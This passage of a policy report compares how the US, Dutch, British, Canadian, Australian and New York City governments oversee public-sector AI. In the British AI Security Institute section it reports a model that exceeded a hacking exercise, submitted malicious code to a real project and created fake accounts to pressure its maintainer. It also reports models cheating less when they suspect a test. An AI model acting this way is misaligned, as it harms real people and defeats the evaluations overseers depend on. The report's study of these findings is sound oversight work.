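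Someone may have tested the data, but without the missing documents, an independent reviewer had nothing to review, and a new employee could not repeat the test after the data changed. OxRec's faults lasted seven years partly because people trusted that someone else had checked the software.

The IRS agreed with TIGTA and said it had already introduced standard procedures for data. It promised that by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, it would complete the impact assessments for high-impact systems in use. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, but the IRS does not mention a pause in the reply that Bracken quotes. OMB could insist on a pause, while TIGTA can only report the problem and check again later.

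Lack of staff may explain some of the delay. TIGTA reported to Congress that the IRS had lost 25% of its workforce, and GAO found that the cuts had left the IRS with too few skilled people to support or develop AI tools. The IRS would need the same people to test those tools, so an agency that replaces staff with AI can lose its ability to check the AI.

### The Government Accountability Office's framework

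GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single term of 15 years, and only Congress can remove the holder early. In 2021, GAO published a framework for auditing AI that resembles the one the Netherlands Court of Audit issued the same year. Agencies can also use it on themselves, as GAO has suggested to Veterans Affairs. It has four parts, which an auditor could apply to the invented tax model like this:

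- **Governance:** Who is responsible for the model, what is it supposed to achieve, and who can stop it?
- **Data:** Where did the old tax returns come from, and do they represent the taxpayers whom the model will judge? If auditors used to concentrate on small restaurants, the model will have seen many restaurant owners who cheated and few people in other trades who did.
- **Performance:** Does the model find more unpaid tax than the auditors' previous method, and how many honest people does it select?
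- **Monitoring:** Does it still work after Congress changes the tax law, and is the agency still using it for the purpose it was tested for?

GAO applied the framework to AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, checking 11 practices. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that the department had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, which were documenting the sources of the data used to develop a tool for detecting personal information and assessing whether those data were reliable. TIGTA later found the same kinds of records missing at the IRS. GAO made eight recommendations to Homeland Security.

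The framework makes audits easier to compare and prevents an agency from presenting a well-staffed committee as proof that its model works. But it gives auditors questions without setting standards for acceptable answers. For example, it does not specify how many honest taxpayers a model may select, so the agency or Congress still has to decide.

### Military AI and the limits of ten cases

The Department of Defense is exempt from the public inventories, as GAO noted in its study of generative AI. Congress therefore depends heavily on reviews such as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), which examined whether the department follows its own rules for "Responsible AI". Defence officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that they thought the true number was probably higher.

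The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In 2021 it set six priority areas for putting them into practice, including governance, the trust of the soldiers who use the systems, and a trained workforce. A 2022 plan turned these areas into 64 tasks. The chief digital and AI officer writes the guidance, and the military services and agencies carry it out. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.

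In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) give the main results.

| Question about the selected use | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Has the component taken any step on governance? | 10 yes |
| Has it set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 yes |
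| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the system's requirements match the department's tenets? | 4 said none did |

In military purchasing, requirements state what a system has to do. If none of them reflects the tenets, the developer may have no specific obligation to make the system easy to monitor, for example, and the department may have to pay for that work later. The "did not know" answers are worrying because the people who answered for the three systems could not say whether the systems had monitoring plans, though some may well have them.

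The survey cannot show how common these gaps are, and GAO warned against using it that way. It covered ten of the 378 uses, less than 3%. Even if GAO had drawn those ten at random, finding four with no matching requirements would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%, using a 95% confidence interval. But each component supplied one case, so a service with a hundred systems counted as much as an agency with five. Respondents also described their own systems, and GAO's survey did not test whether, for example, a targeting system hit the right target.

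Ten cases can still prove that a problem exists. For instance, the Marine Corps reported that tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. Even one such answer shows that the department cannot assume every component has the tools and information it needs, and Congress can use it to decide what to ask the other components.

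The evidence about the central office is stronger because it does not depend on the sample. A council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covered most of the survey period. Officials attributed the gap to other work, such as a toolkit for generative AI. Staff at four components told GAO that they had problems during those months that collaboration could have helped with. The council had started meeting again but still had no charter setting how often it should meet.

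*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI division, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. The chief digital and AI officer's staff thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. That officer used to report to the deputy secretary of defence but since August 2025 has reported to the undersecretary for research and engineering, who is one level lower and closer to the people who develop new technology.

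The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force and redefines Responsible AI to include models free from AI companies' usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon has an argument, because elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. But without those limits, the department's own checks matter more, and most of the posts responsible for them were empty.

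GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed by email, but it may take time to act, since GAO's earlier recommendation of a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce was still open in September 2025. GAO has no binding power, and it has now taken the strongest step available to it by suggesting that Congress order the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

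### A model for national security AI

GAO reviews military AI only occasionally, and M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. In 2024, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU proposed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model for overseeing national security AI.

The president appoints the board's five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They review counterterrorism programmes to see whether the government balances security with privacy and civil liberties. Agencies must give the board the records it needs, including classified ones, and it can ask the attorney general to subpoena a private company. It publishes as much of its findings as secrecy rules allow.

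The board cannot give agencies orders, but it has had influence. After Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the board examined the programme with access to the classified evidence. In 2014 it concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis, and it found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. Outside critics had already made the legal argument, but they could not have checked the intelligence agencies' claims about the programme's results.

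A similar body could examine, for example, a model that recommends travellers for extra questioning. Unlike the travellers, its staff could read the classified test results, compare false alarms among groups, and publish a summary without revealing how the model works.

The board would need changes before it could do this job for all national security AI. Its remit is limited to counterterrorism, so it could not examine a system that picks targets in a conventional war. The law also denies it access to information about covert action. Lawyers can assess a surveillance programme from its rules, but they would need engineers to help them assess a machine-learning model, because its behaviour depends on its data. Congress could fix all of these problems with a new law and more money, but protecting the board's members from dismissal is harder.

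### How the watchdogs lost their leaders

On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". The law lets a president dismiss an inspector general but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons for each case, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, including the former inspectors general of the defence, agriculture and veterans departments. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals broke the law, but refused to reinstate the eight because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

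The ruling shows how little a notice rule protects an overseer. The required delay is supposed to give Congress time to object and make the president state a reason in public, but Congress got neither the time nor a reason, and the inspectors still lost their jobs. The agriculture and veterans offices both published critical findings on AI after their leaders were dismissed, but it is harder to know whether the offices avoided other subjects. An acting head who hopes for the permanent post, or just wants to keep the current one, may prefer to audit missing paperwork rather than a project the president favours.

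Three days after the inspectors general lost their posts, the White House dismissed all three of the board's Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three to make formal decisions. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Ed Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour in May 2025, reasoning that the board could not oversee the executive branch if the president could dismiss its members at will. An appeals court then suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal.

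The government has a serious legal argument. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president, whom voters can hold responsible for the executive branch's conduct. The government argues that executive officials who do not have to answer to the president do not answer to anyone voters chose. In 1935, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of some expert commissions from dismissal without cause, but it has since narrowed that exception. In May 2025, it let Trump keep two members of labour boards out of office during their lawsuits, although the law gave them this protection.

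The government also argued, more simply, that the law gives the privacy board's members fixed terms but does not say that the president needs a reason to dismiss them. Congress has written such protection into many other laws, so its absence here may be deliberate. The dismissed members could reply that an earlier version of the law had let members serve "at the pleasure of the President", and that Congress dropped those words in 2007 when it made the board an independent agency. Their case is also stronger because the board does not fine anyone, make rules or command officials, so protecting its members takes very little executive power away from the president.

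On the text alone, the government's reading of the board's law is at least as natural as Walton's. Congress therefore has reason to state protection from dismissal explicitly in any law creating a similar board for AI, though the courts might still strike it down. Even if a president can legally dismiss an overseer, doing so gives people less reason to trust the successor's report when it finds nothing wrong.

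GAO is safer because it belongs to Congress, and it can criticise a military AI system without fear of dismissal by the president. However, Congress could not give GAO the power to switch that system off. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that Congress cannot give executive powers to the comptroller general, who heads GAO, because Congress can remove the comptroller general from office.

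## Britain's AI Security Institute and its assurance market

No single body in Britain oversees the AI that the government uses. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, tests the most powerful models, often before companies release them, but it does not check the tools that departments build on those models. Departments describe some of these tools in public records. Parliament's auditors occasionally report on the tools, and the Information Commissioner can act when one breaks privacy law. Ministers hope that private firms will supply much of the remaining scrutiny.

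### What the institute tests

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has run tests since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. AISI says it studied more than 30 of the most capable systems in about two years, examining their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. By comparison, the Dutch data protection authority's algorithm directorate gets €3.6 million.

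In July 2026, one of the institute's tests went wrong. Researchers had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated computer network, a standard hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and lacked the safeguards against hacking that the company puts on its general-release models. Testers want these safeguards off so they can see what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

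The attack caused no real harm. The institute published an incident report within days, investigated the model's behaviour and improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Few of the departments described in earlier sections have been as open about their failures.

### Access by agreement

No British law obliges a company to hand over a model, so the institute depends on voluntary agreements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers usually arrange access through a separate contract with each outside tester, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that the developer can strongly influence when the test takes place, what it covers and what the tester may publish. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with models before release (*The people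 testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

The institute cannot block the release of a model, and government departments can buy one without its approval. It also cannot compel companies to give it access, so a company that disliked a critical finding could offer less next time. The institute therefore has to stay useful to the companies it tests. It probably is useful to them, since few outsiders have comparable expertise in dangerous capabilities, but a regulator with a legal right to access models would not depend on this.

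The institute's position inside the government changed in the same month as the incident. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute, and moved the institute to a new unit at Number 10, the prime minister's office. This brings its findings closer to the person who can act on them. For example, Number 10 published the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, a day after it was dated. But no law specifically protects the institute, so a prime minister can also shrink or close it.

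The institute's leadership has also overlapped with the government's efforts to promote AI. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. As adviser, Leung supported work on the public sector and economic growth as well as national security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. The overlap gave the institute influence, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if the institute ever had to judge the government's own projects.

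### What a model test tells a benefits office

Suppose a department wants to use a general-purpose model to summarise benefit claimants' documents for caseworkers. The institute has tested the model and found that it gives little help to people who want to build weapons. That finding is useful, but the department still knows very little about how well the model summarises claimants' documents.

| Question | What a test of the model can show | What someone has to test in the finished tool |
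|---|---|---|
| Can people misuse it? | Whether the model helps with hacking or weapons | Whether a claimant can hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document |
| Is it accurate? | How capable the model is in general | How often it misreads payslips, rent agreements and medical letters |
| Is it fair? | Perhaps some general biases | Whether it makes more mistakes for people with irregular work or poor English |
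| Will staff catch its mistakes? | Nothing | How often caseworkers notice a wrong summary |
| Will it keep working? | How one version behaved | What happens after a change to the model, the instructions or the benefit rules |

Small error rates can also add up across a claim, which a general test would not reveal. If the model reads 98% of payslips correctly and each claim contains six, it will misread at least one payslip in about 11% of claims, assuming errors are independent. A department that saw only the 98% figure might think the tool was ready.

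Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means testing one part of a system and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. They write about AI companies, but the idea applies at least as well to government departments, which add their own data, rules, software and staff to the model. Most of the failures in earlier sections came from such additions. For instance, the Dutch probation service's own software applied OxRec's published formulas to the wrong groups.

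The institute helps departments indirectly by giving away testing software. AISI released its Inspect toolkit openly and in June 2026 added parts of the software behind its own evaluations. It also published a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked, in five languages and in text and speech. A department with competent engineers could run that test on a public chatbot before launch. In May 2026 the institute agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, whose general manager sits on Australia's federal review committee.

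### When a model suspects a test

Even for the questions the institute does study, test results are becoming harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results for a model that its developer had not yet released. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of how a model will behave outside tests.

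The figure does not mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A model that always suspected a test but never changed its behaviour would be no problem for a tester. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

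A small experiment gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour may change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

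Suppose a model cheated at Fable 5.2's two rates, 7% when it suspected a test and 34% when it did not, and suspected a test in 96% of test cases. A tester would see it cheat in about 8% of cases (0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34%). In real work that it did not take for a test, it would cheat about four times as often. This is only an illustration. The experiment was quick and tentative, and used a single added line that peralice chose because it was especially revealing. The line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. The newer model cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, so some of its improvement was probably real.

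Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

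The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real. This is sound advice, because in July the model treated real people as part of an exercise. An AI benefits agent could likewise mistake a real claimant for a test case. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, since a model may behave well because it suspects a test. A department can partly avoid this problem by running a tool on real, current claims without acting on its output, because these are much harder to distinguish from ordinary work than invented scenarios.

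Whether an AI system can recognise that it is being tested matters most for agents that can take actions, and less for the accuracy of a simple scoring model, which cannot recognise a test.

### What departments disclose

The main public source on departments' own systems is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template the government first published in 2021. Each record begins with a short description for the public. A more detailed part covers who is responsible for the tool, which company supplied it, what data it uses, how it affects decisions, how staff oversee it and what risks the department has found. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, with exemptions for reasons such as national security.

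The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but through policy rather than law, and publication was slow. The Public Accounts Committee, whose members of parliament examine government spending, found only 33 records in January 2025. Departments have since published more but, as with the Dutch register, the count does not show how many are missing.

One important system had no public record. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In February 2024, the department's own analysis found that the model selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024, when the Guardian reported on documents that a legal charity, the Public Law Project,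 had obtained through a freedom of information request. The department argued that a person always makes the final decision and that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination. It may have been right, but people outside the department could not judge that without a public record.

The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that replied, 37% already used AI, usually for one or two purposes, 70% were testing or planning uses, and 70% said a lack of skills was a barrier. Its March 2024 report also criticised unclear responsibility for the government's AI plans, which two departments then shared. The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, and that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised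 in 2024 went unfilled. Old systems often hold poor data, and a shortage of engineers hampers testing as well as development, as at the IRS. These figures predate the recent growth of AI agents, but nothing suggests that overseeing AI has become easier since.

Burnham's reorganisation may have made responsibility even less clear. According to Ball, the business department now handles AI adoption, Number 10 handles the institute, and the culture department has the government's AI incubator and the Government Digital Service, which looks after the transparency standard. The digital service used to rely on the Cabinet Office's authority at the centre of government to overcome resistance from other departments, and the culture department has little political influence. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warns that separating AI policy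 from digital and data policy will make good decisions harder. Ministers argue that the change spreads technology expertise across the government instead of keeping it in one department. That could help individual projects, but it makes nobody responsible for finding the records that departments have not published.

### What the Information Commissioner can order

The Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, has binding power over departments. The office can demand information, carry out a compulsory audit and order a department to change or stop its use of personal data. It can fine a public body up to £17.5 million. Since 2022, the office has fined public bodies only in the most serious cases and has mostly issued public reprimands instead, because a fine would take money from services people rely on. The Dutch experience with the tax authority supports this reasoning, but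 a department that expects no fine has less reason to worry about a weak assessment.

In March 2024, the regulator found that the Home Office, the interior ministry, had not properly assessed the privacy intrusion of a trial that tracked up to 600 migrants with electronic tags. It ordered the department to improve its policies and privacy information, and warned it against future tracking on the same basis. The trial had ended three months earlier. AI was not central to the case, but the regulator has the same powers over any government algorithm that uses personal data.

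Parliament has since loosened one of the rules that the regulator enforces. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant decisions without human involvement in more situations, as long as people are told about the decision, can contest it and can ask for a person to step in. It keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. Given Green's evidence about human checks, the change need not be a disaster, but it shifts more of the protection to after the decision, when the person affected has to notice the mistake and complain.

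### A market of 524 companies

The UK government is relying partly on a commercial market to address the lack of outside checks. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees, and values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024. It predicts that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if more organisations adopt AI. The roadmap also gives a figure of 161 British assurance firms, so the 524 probably include many companies for which assurance is a sideline. Independent firms that check other organisations' systems make up a fairly small part of the market.

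The plan describes the market's quality as unclear. Existing certificates in AI assurance are hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. Technical standards are still developing. The plan cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms struggle to hire people who know both machine learning and the law, and their clients often refuse to share the information needed for a proper check.

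The government considered three ways to raise standards.

| Option | What a customer would learn | Why the government held back |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual professionals | That the person doing the check has suitable skills | The field still lacks agreed skills and training, so the groundwork must come first |
| Certify a process, such as a bias audit | That the firm follows a recognised method | Methods are still changing, and certification can be slow and expensive |
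| Accredit whole firms | That the firm is competent and impartial | The market is young and the firms' services vary too much |

The government chose to begin with professionals. It planned a consortium of professional and standards bodies. In its first year, the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurance professionals need, and list the information each type of check requires. A certificate or register could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. The plan also created an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026.

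This order is sensible because an official certificate issued too early could make a poor method look reliable. According to the plan, certifying a process may also suggest a consensus that does not exist. But a certified person can still do a bad audit if the client withholds the data, and a voluntary code cannot force the client to provide it. The plan also does not require departments to commission outside checks. The science and technology department, which was to convene the consortium, no longer exists.

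A government buyer therefore still has to judge the auditor. A department that wants an audit of its benefits tool could ask to see a previous report, check whether the auditors ran the software themselves, and include a term in the supplier's contract that gives auditors access to the test data.

### Who pays the checker

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for private auditors, though they write about the companies that develop the most advanced AI, not about government departments. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because some details of a model have to stay secret and the rest takes an expert to interpret. They also argue that companies should not assess themselves, and that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the checking. Financial auditors already read companies' confidential records and publish conclusions that investors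 rely on, and AI auditors could work the same way.

One proposal sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet. Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would also lapse when the facts behind them change, for example after a major update. A department could use this scale to ask a supplier how much an audit proves.

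The obvious objection is that the organisation being audited usually pays the auditor. An auditor who fails a system may lose next year's fee to a more lenient competitor, and both sides know this before the audit begins. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of falsifying its accounts, had paid its auditor more for consulting than for auditing. The people with most to lose from a weak audit, such as benefit claimants, are not the auditor's clients.

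Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would set standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly firm. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in a larger market, but they also know better than most what testers lack.

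Disclosure helps readers discount a doubtful report, but the auditor still depends on the client's fee. Oversight of the auditors would do more, because a firm that could lose its accreditation would have to worry about more than keeping its client happy. However, a body to accredit auditors takes years to build, and demand for audits is growing faster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House unit has given developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Because the developers will do the hiring, how auditors are paid will soon be a practical question.

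British departments have the same conflict when they commission audits of their own tools, because a department that has promised savings wants its tool to pass. The evidence for those savings may also be weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, examined claims about AI and productivity in the public sector in its 2026 briefing *Measuring up*. It warned that such claims already shape policy and spending and need more rigorous assessment, according to *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026). An article by a member of the institute's staff, also titled *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), adds that the value of a public service is hard even to define. The institute's briefing does not test whether audits or transparency rules work.

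According to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*, favourable results often get more attention than null or contradictory ones, and AI companies that fund studies can influence the questions researchers ask and how they present the answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants longer, more independent studies, and it wants departments to measure error rates and service quality from the start. Suppose a tool saves caseworkers ten minutes on each of 1,000 claims, or about 167 hours, but causes 30 extra wrong decisions that each take six hours to correct. The corrections would take 180 hours, more than the tool saved, but an evaluation that counted only the time caseworkers spent on claims would still show a saving.

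British government departments cannot choose who audits their accounts. Parliament funds the National Audit Office to do this, and the office hires private firms to carry out some of its financial audits. It could use the same arrangement for high-risk AI, choosing which systems to audit and which firms to hire. The firms would still want more work, but their client would be an auditor that gains nothing from a tool's launch.

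## Regulator-led and agency-led oversight compared

A British department can choose whether an outsider checks its AI, although it cannot choose who audits its accounts. Some governments give agencies more choice over AI oversight, and others give them less. The table compares seven arrangements in five countries. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) is the only regulator among them with full binding power. Canada, Australia and New York City rely mainly on agency-led review. The Dutch justice inspectorate and the American auditors investigate and report, and the British institute tests models that departments may later buy.

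| | Legal basis | Stage of review | Who selects the systems | Binding power | Access to data and code | Duty to publish | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch justice inspectorate** | Supervisor within the justice ministry | After seven years of use | The inspectorate | None | Read the source code | Published its full report | Found OxRec's swapped formulas; the probation service suspended the tool |
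| **Dutch AP** | GDPR now, AI Act once a Dutch law passes | Mostly after launch | The AP | Orders, bans and fines | Can demand information; under the AI Act, code only if other checks fail | National report twice a year | Fined the tax authority twice, but many of its selection rules still lack written reasons |
| **Canada's impact assessment** | Treasury Board directive | Before launch | The department, through its own score | Treasury Board approves the highest-impact systems; reviewers only advise | Reviewers may ask for code | Assessment, and at least a summary of the peer review | A public register of 409 uses that does not show who complied |
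| **Australia's committees** | Government policy | Before launch; the federal one also after incidents | The agency, through its own risk rating | None | What the agency submits | Federal communiqués promised | New South Wales asked for changes to every early project; the federal committee has just begun |
| **New York City's office** | City charter | Before launch | The office, perhaps only from what agencies provide | "Corrective action", undefined | No stated right to code | List of assessed tools | No public sign of work by September 2026 |
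| **US federal agencies and auditors** | White House memo for agencies, statutes for auditors | Agencies before launch, auditors afterwards | Agencies label their systems; inspectors general choose most of their audits, and Congress requests or requires most of GAO's | Agencies must stop systems that break the rules; auditors cannot make them | Auditors have a right to agency records | Inventories and waivers, with exemptions | Auditors found high-impact tax systems in use without finished assessments |
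| **Britain's AI Security Institute** | No statute | Often before a model's release | The institute, if developers agree | None | By agreement | Partly depends on developers' terms | Studied more than 30 models, but not the tools departments build on them |

Oversight also varies beyond these five countries. In *Scoping an AI assurance regime*, their advice to the New Zealand government, Jackson, Dobbie and colleagues looked at six places, including Estonia and Finland. They found no common approach and concluded that nobody has established a best practice yet. Seven cases cannot establish one either, but they can be used to test some common beliefs about each kind of oversight.

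### Early review by insiders

Agency-led review has the advantage of coming early. Canada, Australia, New York City and the American agencies all plan to review systems before launch, when faults have not yet hurt anyone.

A review before launch can miss many faults and still be worth having. As a rough illustration, suppose a government launches 20 faulty systems, and each wrongs 1,000 people a year for eight years if nobody finds the fault, for a total of 160,000 people. A regulator that examines one system in five, three years after launch, and finds every fault in those it examines would reduce the total to 140,000. A review before launch would achieve the same reduction if it caught one fault in eight. The regulator could prevent more harm by starting with the most harmful systems, and the fear of a fine may prevent some faults altogether.

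The advantage disappears if the review doesn't happen, as was the case for some high-impact systems at the American tax agency. It also shrinks if agencies can keep their worst systems away from reviewers. In Canada and Australia, an outsider reviews a system only if the agency itself scores or rates it high enough, and a low rating saves the agency work.

In some of the cases, overseers inside government were still critical of its systems. The Dutch inspectorate belongs to the ministry responsible for the probation service, yet it produced the most detailed account of faults in any single system in the table. The New South Wales committee advises within the government's own process, though most of its members are outsiders, and it asked for changes to every project in its first year.

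Canada's scheme is agency-led, but the Treasury Board can still stop some launches, because a department needs the Board's approval to operate a system at the highest impact level. Departments score their own systems, so this power applies only when a department has given its system the highest score.

### Regulators that arrive late

The AP is the only outside reviewer in the table that can forbid a ministry to process people's data. But it fined the tax authority only after others had exposed the childcare benefits scandal, and Britain's Information Commissioner acted on the tagging of migrants only after the trial had ended. Regulators often learn about a system from complaints or news reports, usually after something has gone wrong.

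The EU AI Act will bring some of this work forward. From December 2027, public bodies will have to send regulators their rights assessments of high-risk systems, but they will not have to wait for an answer. The Act also normally requires police to get approval for live facial recognition, which shows that a law can give outsiders a veto in advance. Requiring approval for every system would be much harder, since the Dutch tax authority alone has more than a hundred selection models.

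The OxRec case seems to weaken the argument for binding powers. The probation service suspended the tool even though the inspectorate could not issue orders. The AP could have banned some of the tax authority's models, but it asked for an improvement plan instead.

The probation service kept using OxRec for seven months after the inspectors privately warned it, and stopped only when the inspectors published their report. An order could have prevented the assessments made in those months, though it would also have disrupted the service's work. Publicity can partly replace the power to issue binding orders, but it takes longer and works best on an agency that wants to avoid embarrassment.

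### Auditors who cannot order repairs

Audit offices mostly deserve their reputation for finding faults that others are slow to fix. After three years, New York City had not fully carried out any of the state auditors' recommendations, and GAO has had to turn to Congress to get the Defense Department to act.

The American privacy board's report on the bulk collection of phone records is an exception, since Congress ended the collection a year later. Members of Congress already had a political reason to act, and the report gave them evidence from classified files.

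Auditors also have the advantage that the agencies they examine do not decide what they audit. Inspectors general choose most of their own audits, while Congress requests or requires most of GAO's. The AP and the Dutch inspectorate also pick their own cases. All four have publicly documented serious faults in particular government systems. The Canadian and Australian reviewers, who depend on agencies' ratings, have yet to produce a well-known finding of this kind. New South Wales publishes no cases, so these reviewers may have found faults just as bad, and the pattern is only suggestive. It is still a good reason to let any reviewer, inside or outside government, choose some systems to review from those that agencies have rated as safe.

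### A commission with its own researchers

Several writers have proposed designs that combine early review with expertise and some influence. In the report *AI in Criminal Justice*, a student team at Stanford Law School (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) looked for a body that could guide American police forces, prosecutors, courts and probation offices. Most of these agencies are too small to evaluate an AI product, and vendors sell to them directly.

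The team used words to rate four kinds of existing institution on six criteria: ease of creation, expertise, openness, stability, influence and speed. The table summarises the ratings for four of these criteria.

| Model | Ease of creation | Expertise | Stability | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | Easy; the president, Congress or an agency can set one up | Varied members, few staff | Weak; needs renewal every two years | Advice only |
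| Agency of Congress, such as GAO | Hard, but GAO already exists | Permanent staff, though GAO's are often generalists | Strong unless Congress cuts the money | Agencies must respond to GAO |
| Sentencing commission | Hard; needs a law and lasting funds | Members from across the justice system, plus researchers | Strong | Guidelines, binding in some places |
| Congressional subcommittee | Easy; needs a committee vote | Strong on law, weak on technology | Weak; a new Congress can dissolve it | Can draft laws |

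Sentencing commissions, which write guidelines for punishing crimes and revise them as new data come in, had the best balance. Astrachan and colleagues would adapt this model, keeping its mix of members who represent different interests and permanent technical staff, and adding other ways to influence agencies. For instance, a government could pay certain police grants only to forces that test their tools for bias and let people appeal.

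They emphasize permanence because two earlier bodies did not last. The National Commission on Forensic Science won respect for its work, but a new administration phased it out after only four years. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress expert reports on new technology until 1995, when it lost its funding and closed.

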